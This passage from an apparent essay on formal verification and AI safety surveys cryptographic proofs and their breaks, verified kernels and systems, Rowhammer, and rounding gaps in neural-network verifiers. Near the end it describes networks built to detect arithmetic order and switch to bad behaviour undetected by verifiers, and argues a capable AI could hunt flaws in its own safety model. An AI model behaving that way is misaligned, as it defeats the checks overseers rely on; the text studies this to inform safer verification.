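Even if a proof shows that a machine is safe, a buyer has to know that the machine on sale is the one the proof describes. Dickson raises this problem against Dalrymple and colleagues, who hope that all parties will be able to audit a guarantee while trusting one another very little. Anyone can check the steps of the proof, but an inspector may have to take the machine apart to confirm that every wire and transistor matches the description. The user of an online chatbot has no machine to inspect and cannot tell whether the company is running the system the proof describes.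 Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive and continuous inspections.

Ammann's reply treats this as a problem of authentication. Engineers already have partial solutions. For example, a chip can compute a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside. A distant user can then compare the fingerprint with that of the verified software. This works only if the manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted the key. The method also checks only the software, so it would not reveal a car's worn brake pads.

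Tests face the same problem. A carmaker crashes one car into a barrier and sells the customer another, and the customer relies on the factory to build them alike. Dickson's question is therefore no reason to prefer tests to proofs, but it shows that strangers cannot check a guarantee about a machine as easily as a theorem about numbers.

### Limits inside mathematics

Some objections to verification would apply even if every premise about the world were true. The best known is undecidability, as in Alan Turing's halting problem. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, apply a similar argument to AI. They call a system safe if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is safe. It counts as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving each problem for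 which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

The simplest version of their proof concerns an AI that always responds, and always gives the same response to the same question. In this version, a program G asks the AI whether G will stop. G runs forever if the AI answers yes, and stops at once if the AI gives any other response.

1. If the AI answered yes, G would run forever and the answer would be wrong. A safe AI therefore does not answer yes.
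2. Since the AI does not answer yes, G stops.
3. Anyone who trusts the AI to be safe can follow these two steps, and so has a proof that G stops. The AI can never give that answer, so it is not an AGI.

The theorem is correct, but it has little to do with physical safety, because "safe" here means only that the AI makes no false claims. An AI that could solve every problem except G would still not count as an AGI. People have similar blind spots, since nobody can give a correct yes-or-no answer to "Will you answer no to this question?" Panigrahy and Sharan themselves point out that looser definitions of safety and trust may be enough in practice.

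In practice, undecidability means that a verifier cannot approve every harmless program. As Omohundro argues, designers can usually avoid this problem by writing programs that are easy to verify. For example, if a programming language allows only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, every program in it will stop. Such a language is enough for the brake controller, because between measurements it only has to compare two numbers and choose whether to brake.

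The main obstacles to verifying neural networks are their size and, for many tasks, the lack of a specification. Undecidability is not the main obstacle here either, because a typical network computes each output in a fixed number of steps and so is certain to stop. Omohundro's reply is a good one for machines that engineers can design from scratch to be easy to verify, but it does not cover what they cannot design, such as pedestrians.

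## What cryptography shows about proofs and their implementations

Cryptographers have been proving theorems about the security of their systems since the late 1970s, and other people have been trying to break those systems ever since. No other field has tested proofs against intelligent adversaries for so long. Muehlhauser based MIRI's doubts about absolute guarantees on a few of cryptography's failures, which have different causes and remedies.

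### How a security proof works

*Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979) contains one of the earliest security proofs. A user of Rabin's scheme publishes a number n, the product of two large primes that only the user knows. In the simplest version, anyone can encrypt a message x by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n. The user can easily recover x because he knows the primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can recover x without the primes can also find them.

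Take n = 77, which is 7 × 11. Four numbers below 77 have a square that leaves the remainder 16, namely 4, 18, 59 and 73. For example, 18² = 324 = 4 × 77 + 16. Since 18² and 4² leave the same remainder, 77 divides their difference:

18² − 4² = (18 − 4) × (18 + 4) = 14 × 22

But 77 divides neither 14 nor 22, so one of its primes must divide 14 and the other 22. The greatest common divisor of 14 and 77 is 7, and Euclid's algorithm finds such divisors quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits. The roots 4 and 73 would not have revealed the factors, because they add up to 77.

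Now suppose that somebody has a program that breaks the scheme by finding a square root modulo n. They can use it to factor n:

1. Pick a number k at random, say 18, and compute the remainder of its square, 16.
2. Run the program on 16 and call the root it returns r.
3. Compute the greatest common divisor of k − r and n.

The program's input is 16 whether k was 4, 18, 59 or 73, so its output cannot depend on which value was chosen. If it returns 4, the attempt yields a factor when k was 18 or 59, but not when k was 4 or 73. Each attempt therefore succeeds half the time. If the program takes F steps, its owner can expect to factor n in about 2F steps.

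Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction. It shows that breaking the scheme is hard if factoring is hard, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Cryptographers believe it because many capable people have looked for a fast method and failed. Their belief also assumes that nobody can build a large quantum computer, which Peter Shor showed in 1994 could factor quickly.

Rabin extended the theorem to attacks that rarely work. A program that succeeds on only one message in 1,000 would still let its owner factor n in about 2,000F steps. This matters to a bank because a forger could use a computer to try different payment orders until a signature worked. The better-known RSA scheme came with no such theorem. Anyone who can factor n can break RSA, but there might be a way to break it without factoring.

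### Attackers who can do more than the model allows

MIRI recounts that Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, soon noticed a problem with Rabin's scheme. Suppose an attacker picks 18, squares it modulo 77 and persuades the user to decrypt the result, 16. If the user answers 4 or 73, the attacker can factor 77 and read every message encrypted with that key. The attack follows the steps of Rabin's proof, with the user in place of the program. The theorem remains true, but it covers only attackers who have to find square roots themselves.

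Rabin had considered a similar attack on signatures, in which an adversary sends the signer messages to try to learn the primes. The signer adds a random suffix of, say, 60 bits to each message and scrambles the result with a public hash function, so the adversary has no effective control over the number whose root the signer computes.

Encryption needed a different repair. In *Simplified OAEP for the RSA and Rabin Functions*, Boneh (2001) adds random bits and a fixed pattern to each message before squaring it. The receiver rejects any message without the pattern, so an attacker who squares a random number almost always gets a refusal instead of a root. The new proof covers attackers who can request decryptions, and it still assumes only that factoring is hard, except that it treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no actual program is.

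In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that a server's error messages could reveal the contents of an encrypted message. He attacked a widely used format for RSA messages, in which a valid message starts with two fixed bytes. Some servers returned a particular error message if the bytes were wrong. An attacker who had intercepted the encryption of a message m could choose any multiplier s and alter the ciphertext so that the server decrypted it to m·s modulo n, where n is part of the public key. Each time the server accepted the result, the attacker learned that this number lay in a narrow range. About a million queries were enough to work out m. The format had no proof of security against such attackers, so the attack did not contradict a theorem, but it helped persuade practitioners that they needed proofs that covered such attackers.

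### Wrong proofs, and what a correct one is worth

The faulty signature proof that MIRI cites, by Boldyreva and colleagues, was for ordered multisignatures, which let several people sign in sequence. The theorem did not follow from its premises, so changing the model would not have helped. In *SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography, Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues call the usual practice of proving security on paper "alarmingly fragile", because errors can go unnoticed for years.

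They recommend machine checking, which has already had some success. Computer-aided analysis influenced the design of TLS 1.3, the current protocol for securing web traffic, and both Firefox and Google's cryptographic library include formally verified code. But Barbosa and colleagues add that a machine-checked proof is only as good as the statement it proves, and even experts can struggle to reconstruct that statement from a long list of implicit assumptions. A proof checker would have caught an invalid step in the OMS proof but would have accepted Rabin's proof.

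The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised calling such schemes "provably secure". They object that the phrase suggests an unconditional theorem, and that many reductions are too loose to guarantee anything at the key sizes people use. Rabin's theorem can illustrate looseness. If factoring n takes 2⁸⁰ steps, a program that forges one signature in 1,000 must take at least 2⁸⁰/2,000 steps, or about 2⁶⁹, which is still a lot. But if the reduction multiplied the work by 2⁶⁰ instead, a correct theorem would guarantee only 2²⁰ steps, about a million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

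The cryptographer Ivan Damgård defended reductions in a 2007 paper, which MIRI cites for the point that they can be useful even if the phrase "provable security" misleads people. Reductions are useful partly because a hundred schemes that reduce to factoring can all rely on the same evidence that factoring is hard. Without reductions, each new scheme would need its own decades of attempted attacks. A reduction also covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they fit the model.

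Koblitz and Menezes are right about the name, and their point about looseness is a good reason to check a theorem's numbers before relying on it. Neither point is a reason to prefer schemes without a proof, because those schemes also depend on unproved assumptions about what attackers can compute.

### Timing

Most security proofs treat a computer as a box that takes an input and returns an output. A real computer also takes time, draws power and gives off radiation, and each of these can be a side channel, meaning that it can leak secret information. TLS long relied on a method that attaches an authentication code to each message, pads the message to a standard length and then encrypts it. One proof of the method's security explicitly required that nobody could tell whether a message was rejected for bad padding or a bad code. The Lucky 13 attack of 2013 broke this condition by measuring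 how long the computer took to reject a message.

Amazon released its TLS software, s2n, in June 2015. It had only about 6,000 lines of code, and three outside teams had evaluated it. Albrecht and Paterson nevertheless found that attackers could exploit its timing, and Amazon corrected the flaw. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, in *Verifiable side-channel security of cryptographic implementations*, then found a bug in the correction. The new code was meant to run a dummy computation whenever a message would otherwise finish too early. Because a boundary was off by one, it also ran the dummy computation for four padding lengths that did not need it. The extra delay was about as large as the one in the Lucky 13 attack, and an attacker could use it to recover a message byte by byte. The complete s2n software was probably still safe, because it also added random delays before reporting an error.

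Almeida and colleagues then proved that their own version does not leak secrets through timing. They assumed that an attacker sees which instructions the program executes and which memory addresses it uses, and proved that neither depends on the secrets. They relied on "the wisdom of practitioners" for this model of leakage and did not claim to justify it.

The model was incomplete for some processors, which take longer to divide some numbers than others. On these processors, a program can execute the same instructions at the same addresses and still leak a secret through the time a division takes. An attack called KyberSlash exploited this in software for Kyber, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Intel now publishes a list of instructions that do not leak through timing when the processor is in a special mode, and a compiler can restrict a program to those instructions whenever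 it handles secrets. A proof about such a program still relies on a physical assumption, but the chip's manufacturer has now specifically promised that the assumption holds.

### Software that departs from the scheme

Kyber won a competition for quantum-resistant cryptography held by the American standards agency NIST. *Towards a new generation of cryptographic software* (Schwabe, 2025) lists what went wrong among the entries. Some proofs were wrong, and others had hidden assumptions or did not apply to the submitted scheme. Some software did not implement the scheme, some had ordinary bugs, and in some cases the compiler introduced a timing leak that was not in the programmer's code.

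Software can easily depart from the scheme it implements, as a line of Kyber code shows. The scheme requires dividing by 3,329 and dropping the remainder. One implementation instead multiplies by 80,635 and drops the last 28 binary digits, which amounts to dividing by about 3,329.02. This gives the correct answers for 3,328 and 3,330, which are 0 and 1, but for 3,329 it gives 0 instead of 1. The shortcut is harmless only if the surrounding code allows for such cases, which someone has to prove.

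Schwabe and more than 30 collaborators spent almost six years connecting Kyber's security proof to the instructions a processor executes. They proved that the specification is secure, that the code implements it, and that the compiler preserves what the code does. Across three processors and three operations, the resulting program ranged from 6% faster to 21% slower than the standard fast version, even though it includes extra protection against one kind of attack.

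The chain still has assumptions at both ends. People translated the official description from a PDF into formal language by hand, and the security theorem replaces one hash function with an ideal random one. Schwabe describes parts of the work as a "massive manual effort", even though Kyber is a small program with an exact specification. New tools in 2025 sped the work up considerably.

### When a hardness assumption turns out to be false

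Even when a reduction is valid and the software implements the scheme faithfully, the underlying problem can be easier than researchers assumed. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two standard assumptions about how hard a problem is. The first concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The paper lowered it to 1.9992. The second concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places, for which they had assumed that the exponent could not go below 3. The paper lowered it to 2.9995.

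Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rest on a related problem, Zero-k-Clique. The problem is to find k points in a network whose connections have weights that add up to zero. Claude instead found a faster way to solve it. It worked without human input and produced 16 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the result, and Anthropic used an AI model to verify the main theorems in Lean.

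Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 has little immediate practical effect. For a list of a billion numbers, it saves less than 2% of the steps, but the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead would make it far slower in practice.

The result does damage the theory of fine-grained cryptography. Ordinary encryption is designed so that an attacker's work grows much faster than any fixed power of the user's. Fine-grained schemes provide a smaller gap, such as n steps for the user and n² for the attacker. *Fine-Grained Complexity in a World without Cryptography* (Alman, Huang and Yeo, 2025) explains the hope that these schemes might survive even if all the usual assumptions of cryptography were false. Any security proof that assumes one of the refuted hypotheses now guarantees nothing as it stands. The schemes themselves may still be usable, because an attacker who needs n^1.9992 steps still does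 far more work than a user who needs n. But their designers would have to restate the theorems with a weaker assumption, which they have less reason than before to trust.

The encryption that protects bank accounts and web traffic relies on problems such as factoring and the lattice problems behind Kyber, not on these hypotheses, and the new algorithm does not solve those problems. It also does not affect several other well-known assumptions in its own field, including one about how hard it is to find four numbers that add up to zero.

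The reductions all remained valid too. For decades, researchers had proved statements of the form "if problem B is easy, then so is problem A", and had taken them as evidence that B was hard. When a version of B turned out to be easier than expected, the same theorems supplied faster algorithms for A. The error was to infer from decades of unsuccessful attempts that the problems were hard. Many researchers had regarded one of the central problems, about finding triangles in networks, as among the most reliably hard in the field. The belief that factoring is hard rests on the same kind of evidence, although far more people have tried to factor, with far more to gain from success.

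### Putting a chip's leakage into the proof

Cryptographers can also extend a proof to cover physical leakage. Even a proof about a chip's circuits leaves out the power they draw unless the model includes it. The usual defence against this leakage is masking, which splits each secret into random shares. To split a secret bit into three shares, the chip picks two bits at random and chooses the third so that the number of ones is odd if the secret is 1 and even if it is 0. Any two shares are then random bits that reveal nothing about the secret.

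Suppose an attacker who measures the chip's power use can guess each share correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. The attacker gets the secret right if the number of wrong guesses is even, which happens with probability (1 + 0.2ᵈ)/2 for d shares. The number of measurements needed to tell this slight advantage from chance grows roughly as 1/0.2²ᵈ.

| Shares | Chance of guessing the bit | Measurements needed, roughly |
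|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 25 |
| 2 | 52% | 625 |
| 3 | 50.4% | 15,600 |
| 4 | 50.08% | 390,000 |

Each extra share multiplies the attacker's work by 25, while the chip's own work grows much more slowly. The factor of 25 depends on the noise in the attacker's measurements. If the attacker could read every share perfectly, splitting the secret would not protect it.

*SoK*, a 2025 survey of methods for microcontrollers by Belaïd, Cassiers and colleagues, lists the conditions a chip must meet for such a proof to apply. The proofs assume that there is enough noise, that each operation leaks information only about its own inputs, and that the noise in different operations is independent. Real chips often violate the last two assumptions. For example, when a chip overwrites one value in a register with another, its power use often depends on which bits change. If the two values are the two shares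 of a secret bit, the bit in the register changes exactly when the secret is 1, so the chip leaks the secret even though it was split.

Programmers can avoid this by never storing two shares in the same register one after the other, but they need to know that the chip has no other such effect. Belaïd and colleagues developed a test for such effects and ran it on a real microcontroller, though they acknowledge that passing it is not a proof. They also replaced the assumption that the noise is fully independent with a weaker one and calculated how much security is lost. An engineer can therefore measure a chip, put the result into the theorem and get a weaker but more credible guarantee. The brake's designer does the same by measuring friction and choosing a smaller b.

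### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution comes closer than anything else in cryptography to Tegmark and Omohundro's ideal of security from the laws of physics. It lets two people agree on a secret key by sending single photons. In the original protocol, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, the sender encodes each bit in one of two ways, chosen at random, and the receiver guesses which way to measure it. By the laws of quantum mechanics, measuring a photon the wrong way randomises the bit, so the two later keep only the bits for which their choices matched.

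An eavesdropper who intercepts every photon has to guess as well. Half the guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess randomises a bit, which then has a half chance of arriving with the wrong value. So a quarter of the bits the two people keep will disagree. If they compare 100 bits, the chance of seeing no disagreement is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. The argument doesn't depend on assumptions about factoring or the eavesdropper's computers.

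In 2010 Lydersen and colleagues showed how to eavesdrop on two commercial systems without causing these errors. They shone bright light into the receiver's detectors, which stopped reacting to single photons and responded only to pulses above a certain strength. The eavesdropper measures each photon and sends the receiver a bright pulse encoding the result. If the receiver measures the same way as the eavesdropper, the whole pulse reaches one detector and registers. Otherwise the pulse splits between two detectors, and each half is too weak to register. The receiver therefore records only bits the eavesdropper already knows, and the comparison shows nothing unusual.

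The attack worked without violating quantum mechanics because the proofs assumed detectors that respond to single photons, and the real detectors did not do so under bright light. Manufacturers could add a sensor for bright light, but the proof would then depend on the sensor working and on attackers having no other way to control the detectors.

Device-independent protocols remove the assumption. Each of the two people has a device, which they treat as a sealed box. In every round, each person gives their box a random bit and gets a bit back. They win if the two answers match, except when both inputs were 1, in which case the answers must differ. Boxes that follow instructions prepared in advance can win at most 75% of the time, because no set of instructions works for all four combinations of inputs. Boxes that share entangled particles can win about 85% of the time.

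If the boxes win clearly more than 75% of the rounds, nobody, not even the manufacturer, can have fixed all the answers in advance. The win rate also limits how much an eavesdropper can know about the answers. Blinded detectors would fail this test as long as the two people count the rounds in which a box gives no answer, because such detectors only repeat what the eavesdropper sends.

The proof still assumes that quantum mechanics is correct, that the inputs are random, and that the boxes don't secretly transmit their answers to anyone. But this list is much shorter, and it no longer includes a description of how the detectors work. In the terms used for cautious world models, the proof allows the boxes to do anything quantum mechanics permits.

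The weaker assumptions greatly reduce performance. In 2022 a team at Oxford used the method to produce a key of 95,628 bits, about 12 kilobytes, in roughly eight hours over a distance of two metres. This is good evidence that a proof can rest on physical law with few further assumptions. The method works because users can check a key's security from statistics they collect themselves. Nobody knows a comparable test for whether a robot or a chatbot is safe.

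### How far the analogy with AI goes

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had found an attack on the SSH2 protocol, expected safety proofs for advanced AI to be more error-prone than security proofs, "probably by a large margin". In an online discussion, he said that even after decades of research, cryptographers were still publishing wrong proofs and wrong definitions of security. Another participant objected that proofs of an algorithm's correctness seem to fail less often. Dai suggested that this is because people can test an algorithm and discard it if it fails, so they seldom try to prove a false claim about one, and because correctness is easier to define than security. He thought an AI's friendliness would be even harder to test and to define than security.

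Dai was comparing cryptography with the hardest problem in AI safety. Narrower systems can pose an easier problem than cryptography does. The brake's requirement, that the gap never shrinks to zero, is simpler than any modern definition of secure encryption, and engineers can test a brake on a track. Dai's argument applies to an AI that has to respect human interests in general, because nobody has a definition of respecting those interests that researchers could correct.

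Cryptographers did not get their definitions right the first time either. They learned from Rivest and Bleichenbacher that an attacker may be able to get messages decrypted, and later proofs covered such attackers. These corrections depended on public attacks. Researchers could publish a break, users could replace the software, and the next definition was better. Schwabe's list comes from a competition that opened entries to public attack before anyone relied on them.

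A safety proof for a new AI system would start without such a history, and Dai doubted that there would be decades to build one. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis suggests that AI can do some of this work much faster, since an AI did in one session what decades of human research had not. An AI could search a proposed safety specification for loopholes in the same way. But it could check a 3SUM algorithm against an exact definition, whereas someone has to judge whether a supposed loophole in a specification of human interests would cause harm. Some mistakes would also show up only after deployment, and developers may not be able to withdraw a very capable AI as easily as Amazon corrected s2n.

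The adversary is also different. Cryptography's record is too pessimistic a guide to proofs about ordinary machines, because hazards such as ice are not aimed at the weakest point of a brake. But the record may be too optimistic when the proof is about an AI more intelligent than its makers. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the whole design except for a secret key. That key gives the defender an enormous advantage, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker has to try while adding almost no work for the user.

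But no cryptographic key can make an AI's own decisions safe. If the AI is the adversary, it is already inside the system that the proof describes, and people want to give it real work. It could look for errors in the world model just as an attacker looks for a side channel, and its makers have no easy way to double the difficulty of finding them.

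## Whether a proof holds for the software and hardware that actually run

For a proof about an AI system to hold for a real machine, the software and hardware must be shown to match the design in the proof. Schwabe's team did this for the encryption scheme Kyber down to the level of the processor's instructions. This table shows the levels of the automatic brake, from its design down to its transistors.

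| Level | What a proof can show | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The braking rule keeps the gap above zero | The code follows the rule |
| Source code | The code follows the rule for every input | The compiler translates the code correctly |
| Compiled program | The machine instructions follow the rule | The processor executes instructions as its manual describes |
| Circuit design | The circuit executes the instructions correctly | The factory built that circuit, and its parts work |
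| Transistors | The circuit works if each transistor stays within stated limits | The limits, which engineers have to measure |

Source code can depart from a proved rule without any obvious mistake. Suppose the programmer stores the car's speed in millimetres per second and uses the same 32-bit whole numbers as Hähnle's Java example. At 46 m/s (166 km/h), the square of the speed still fits. At 47 m/s it is 2,209,000,000, which a typical processor stores as −2,085,967,296. The program then computes a braking distance of −130 m and a total of −107 m, and the car never brakes because every gap is larger than that.

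The programmer might add a check that brakes fully if the square is negative, but a C compiler may delete that check. The C standard doesn't define what happens when the square is too large to store as a signed integer, so the compiler can assume that this never happens, and then the square cannot be negative.

Compilers also have bugs. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on random programs and found more than 325 bugs. They also tested CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, for about six years of processor time and found no case in which its proved parts produced wrong code. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes an attempt to have Claude prove a central guarantee of the Rust language, that code not marked "unsafe" never touches invalid memory. Claude instead returned dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads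 freed memory.

Claude also found more than 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the operating system's kernel. The verifier is a gatekeeper in everyday use, so its flaws suggest that a gatekeeper placed in front of an AI could have flaws too.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The proof of the seL4 kernel reaches the compiled program. Its specification describes how the kernel should respond to every request. In 2009 the developers proved that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow, and in 2013 researchers extended the result to the machine instructions for one type of ARM processor. If B stands for the set of possible behaviours, they showed that

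B(instructions) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(specification)

The specification is a sound overapproximation of the kernel, meaning that it includes every behaviour the kernel can produce. So if no behaviour in the specification lets one program overwrite another's memory without permission, no sequence of instructions in the kernel does either.

Secrecy doesn't carry over as easily from a specification to a program that meets it. Suppose a specification allows a program to print either 0 or 1. A program that prints a secret bit meets this specification but reveals the secret. The developers therefore needed a separate proof that seL4 can prevent unwanted flows of information. It took 3.5 person-years and was complete in November 2012.

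The developers' published assumptions have included working hardware and the correctness of some hand-written assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the kernel's management of the processor's caches. The developers also assume that devices able to write directly to memory are absent or trustworthy.

### The fine print

Few users read such a list closely. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, compare a proof's assumptions to the small print of an insurance policy. They found more than 8,300 web pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

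The information flow proof for the seL4 kernel relied on an assumption implicit in its model of the hardware. Its developers warned that the theorem might still hold even if the kernel failed to clear some part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons discovered such a fault on the processor the proof covered. ARM processors record whether a program has started a certain kind of memory access, and seL4 did not clear this record when it switched between programs, so one program could signal to another that it was not supposed to communicate with. The model omitted the record because the kernel never used it.

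The developers then used a much more detailed model of the processor to try to prove that they had missed nothing else of this kind. This was a good use of proof because the attempt forced them to account for every piece of state in the new model.

The same theorem assumes that the kernel has switched off interrupts, the signals devices send when they have new data, so programs have to check each device repeatedly. Some users care only about keeping programs out of each other's memory and want to leave interrupts on. A weaker theorem may well hold for their systems, but the published one does not apply.

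Murray and van Oorschot call such restrictions side effects of a proof, and ask how many of them also stop real attacks. In one case, cryptographers added an extra message to the WireGuard protocol so that they could prove it secure with standard techniques, but it was unclear to outsiders whether the message also prevented an attack.

When one of a proof's assumptions fails, how much the proof is still worth depends on which assumption it was. The channel that Lyons found let programs exchange information but not overwrite each other's memory, so it was no reason to doubt the theorem that ruled out such overwriting.

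### Faults in verified distributed systems

The best evidence of how verified software fails comes from distributed systems, which keep copies of data on several servers so that the service survives if one of them crashes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and checked whether faults in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 faults:

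| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could cause IronFleet's tools to accept an incorrect program |

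A search lasting more than eight months found no faults in the verified protocols, the complicated rules by which servers agree with one another. Even mature unverified systems of the same kind have many such faults. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked, although the sample was only three research prototypes.

Nine of the 11 faults in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. One of these nine arose in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified program. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of one kind of memory while listing the requests the first had missed. The proof did not cover this because its model had no limit on memory.

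To demonstrate the fault in IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines of the program to switch off its protection against repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include this protection, but application programmers generally expect it.

The faults were concentrated in a few hundred lines where verified and unverified parts meet, so Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for that code. The tools detected 13 of the 16 faults. A proof can therefore make testing more efficient, because testers know which code to focus on.

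Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the study made the wrong comparison. A manager with a fixed budget wants to know whether proofs produce more reliable software than other methods would for the same money. The objection is fair, and the study's comparison with unverified systems doesn't answer it.

In a newer case that fits the same pattern, ten AI agents built and verified a version of the zlib compression software without human help, according to kirancodes.me. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that testing with Claude's help found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs. It did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run.

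### Rowhammer

Nearly every proof about a program assumes that memory keeps what the program stores there. A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip typically renews it every 64 milliseconds. The capacitors are arranged in rows, and each access to one row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program accesses the same row often enough before the next renewal, a neighbouring capacitor can lose its charge, flipping a bit that the program never wrote to.

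In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules and caused bits to flip in 110 of them by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. As few as 139,000 accesses were enough, and a program can make more than a million in 64 milliseconds. A year later, researchers at Google used the effect to take control of a Linux computer by flipping bits in the tables that determine which memory a program may use.

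Programming languages and processor manuals define what an instruction does to the address it names, but they don't cover its effects on neighbouring rows of memory. A proof based on those definitions therefore cannot rule out Rowhammer.

A more cautious model could allow some bits to flip, for example at most one in each group of 64. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each group and can repair a single error, so a proof could succeed under this assumption. But researchers have flipped several bits in one group and bypassed the correction. The limit on flipped bits is a physical assumption, like the minimum braking force, and engineers have to test it on real chips.

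### A proof for every clock cycle

Engineers can at least extend a proof from the instructions to the circuit that executes them. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) does this with Parfait, a framework for hardware security modules, which are small separate computers that guard secrets. For example, a website certificate authority may keep its signing key in such a module. The module signs messages for the authority's server but has no command that reveals the key, so a hacker who takes over the server cannot copy it.

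Such a module can answer every query correctly and still leak a secret. Suppose it checks a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The more digits are right at the start of a guess, the longer the module takes to answer. An attacker who measures the time can find the digits one by one in at most 40 guesses, rather than trying up to 10,000 PINs. A limit of ten wrong guesses would help, but some devices have sent their answer before recording the failed attempt, as the iPhone 5s did because of a bug. An attacker could cut the power after each answer and guess again without the failed attempt counting toward the limit.

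Parfait's definition of security covers leaks like these. It requires that an emulator with no access to the secret be able to reproduce the signals on the module's output wires at every clock tick, using only the specification's answers to queries that any user may send. Parfait proves that such an emulator exists, so the signals cannot contain more information than those answers.

The proof for one signing module covers 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of circuit description. It shows that they leak nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows, which is short enough for people to read carefully. Because the proof covers the circuit running the compiled program, it no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct or that the processor behaves as its manual describes.

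However, the proof covers only digital signals. The circuit description does not include the power the chip draws, the radio waves it gives off or the effect of overheating it. The proof also applies to a real chip only if the factory builds the circuit as described. Athalye chose security modules partly because they are simple enough to verify in full. Some chips for training AI have tens of billions of transistors, so verifying them this way would be a far larger task.

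### Rounding errors in neural networks

Neural networks add another gap between the proof and the system that runs, because they consist almost entirely of arithmetic that computers carry out only approximately. Verifiers for neural networks usually try to prove that small changes to an input, such as slightly brighter pixels in a photograph, cannot change the network's answer. Many of them treat the numbers in the network as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest.

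In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, because the exact answer needs one digit too many. The order of a calculation therefore matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

A verifier that uses real numbers gets 1 both times, so it can certify a claim that is false for the network that people actually run.

In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee about an ordinary trained network. They adjusted images until the verifier only just certified that no small change would alter the network's answer. Then they searched for small changes that would alter it because of rounding errors, and found some.

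Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so that their bounds always contain the exact real-number result. In 2025 Szász and colleagues showed that this isn't enough, because the deployed network doesn't compute the exact result. Its rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can vary from one run to the next. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. The sum above could serve as such a detector, with a result of 1 switching the network to good behaviour and 0 to bad. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

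Szász and colleagues designed these networks to fail in this way, so the result does not show that ordinary networks often do. But the result matters if the network may come from an adversary or if a capable AI helped to build it.

A verifier can allow for every possible order of addition. When a computer adds n numbers in this format, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For the detector above, this bound comes to 4, which is larger than the signal of 1, so a verifier that used it would reject the network. It would also reject many harmless networks. For 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, the bound can reach 0.06, and the uncertainty tends to grow from layer to layer. Language models often use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which can make the uncertainty much larger.

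### Compact proofs

Networks also have far too many possible inputs to check one at a time. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues addressed this problem by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of a few numbers from 0 to 63. For four numbers, one can prove how accurate the network is by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, but for ten numbers there are more than 10¹⁸ inputs.

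They looked for shorter proofs by working out how the network does the task. The network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. Using this explanation, a proof can group the inputs and check only the worst case in each group. The work for one such proof is on the order of 64³, or about 262,000, however long the list is.

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. They found that short proofs needed a good explanation of the network, and that more faithful explanations let them guarantee higher accuracy. The main obstacle is that any simple explanation describes a trained network only approximately. The deviations have no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof has to assume that they all reduce accuracy as much as possible. These worst-case assumptions compound from one step of the calculation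 to the next.

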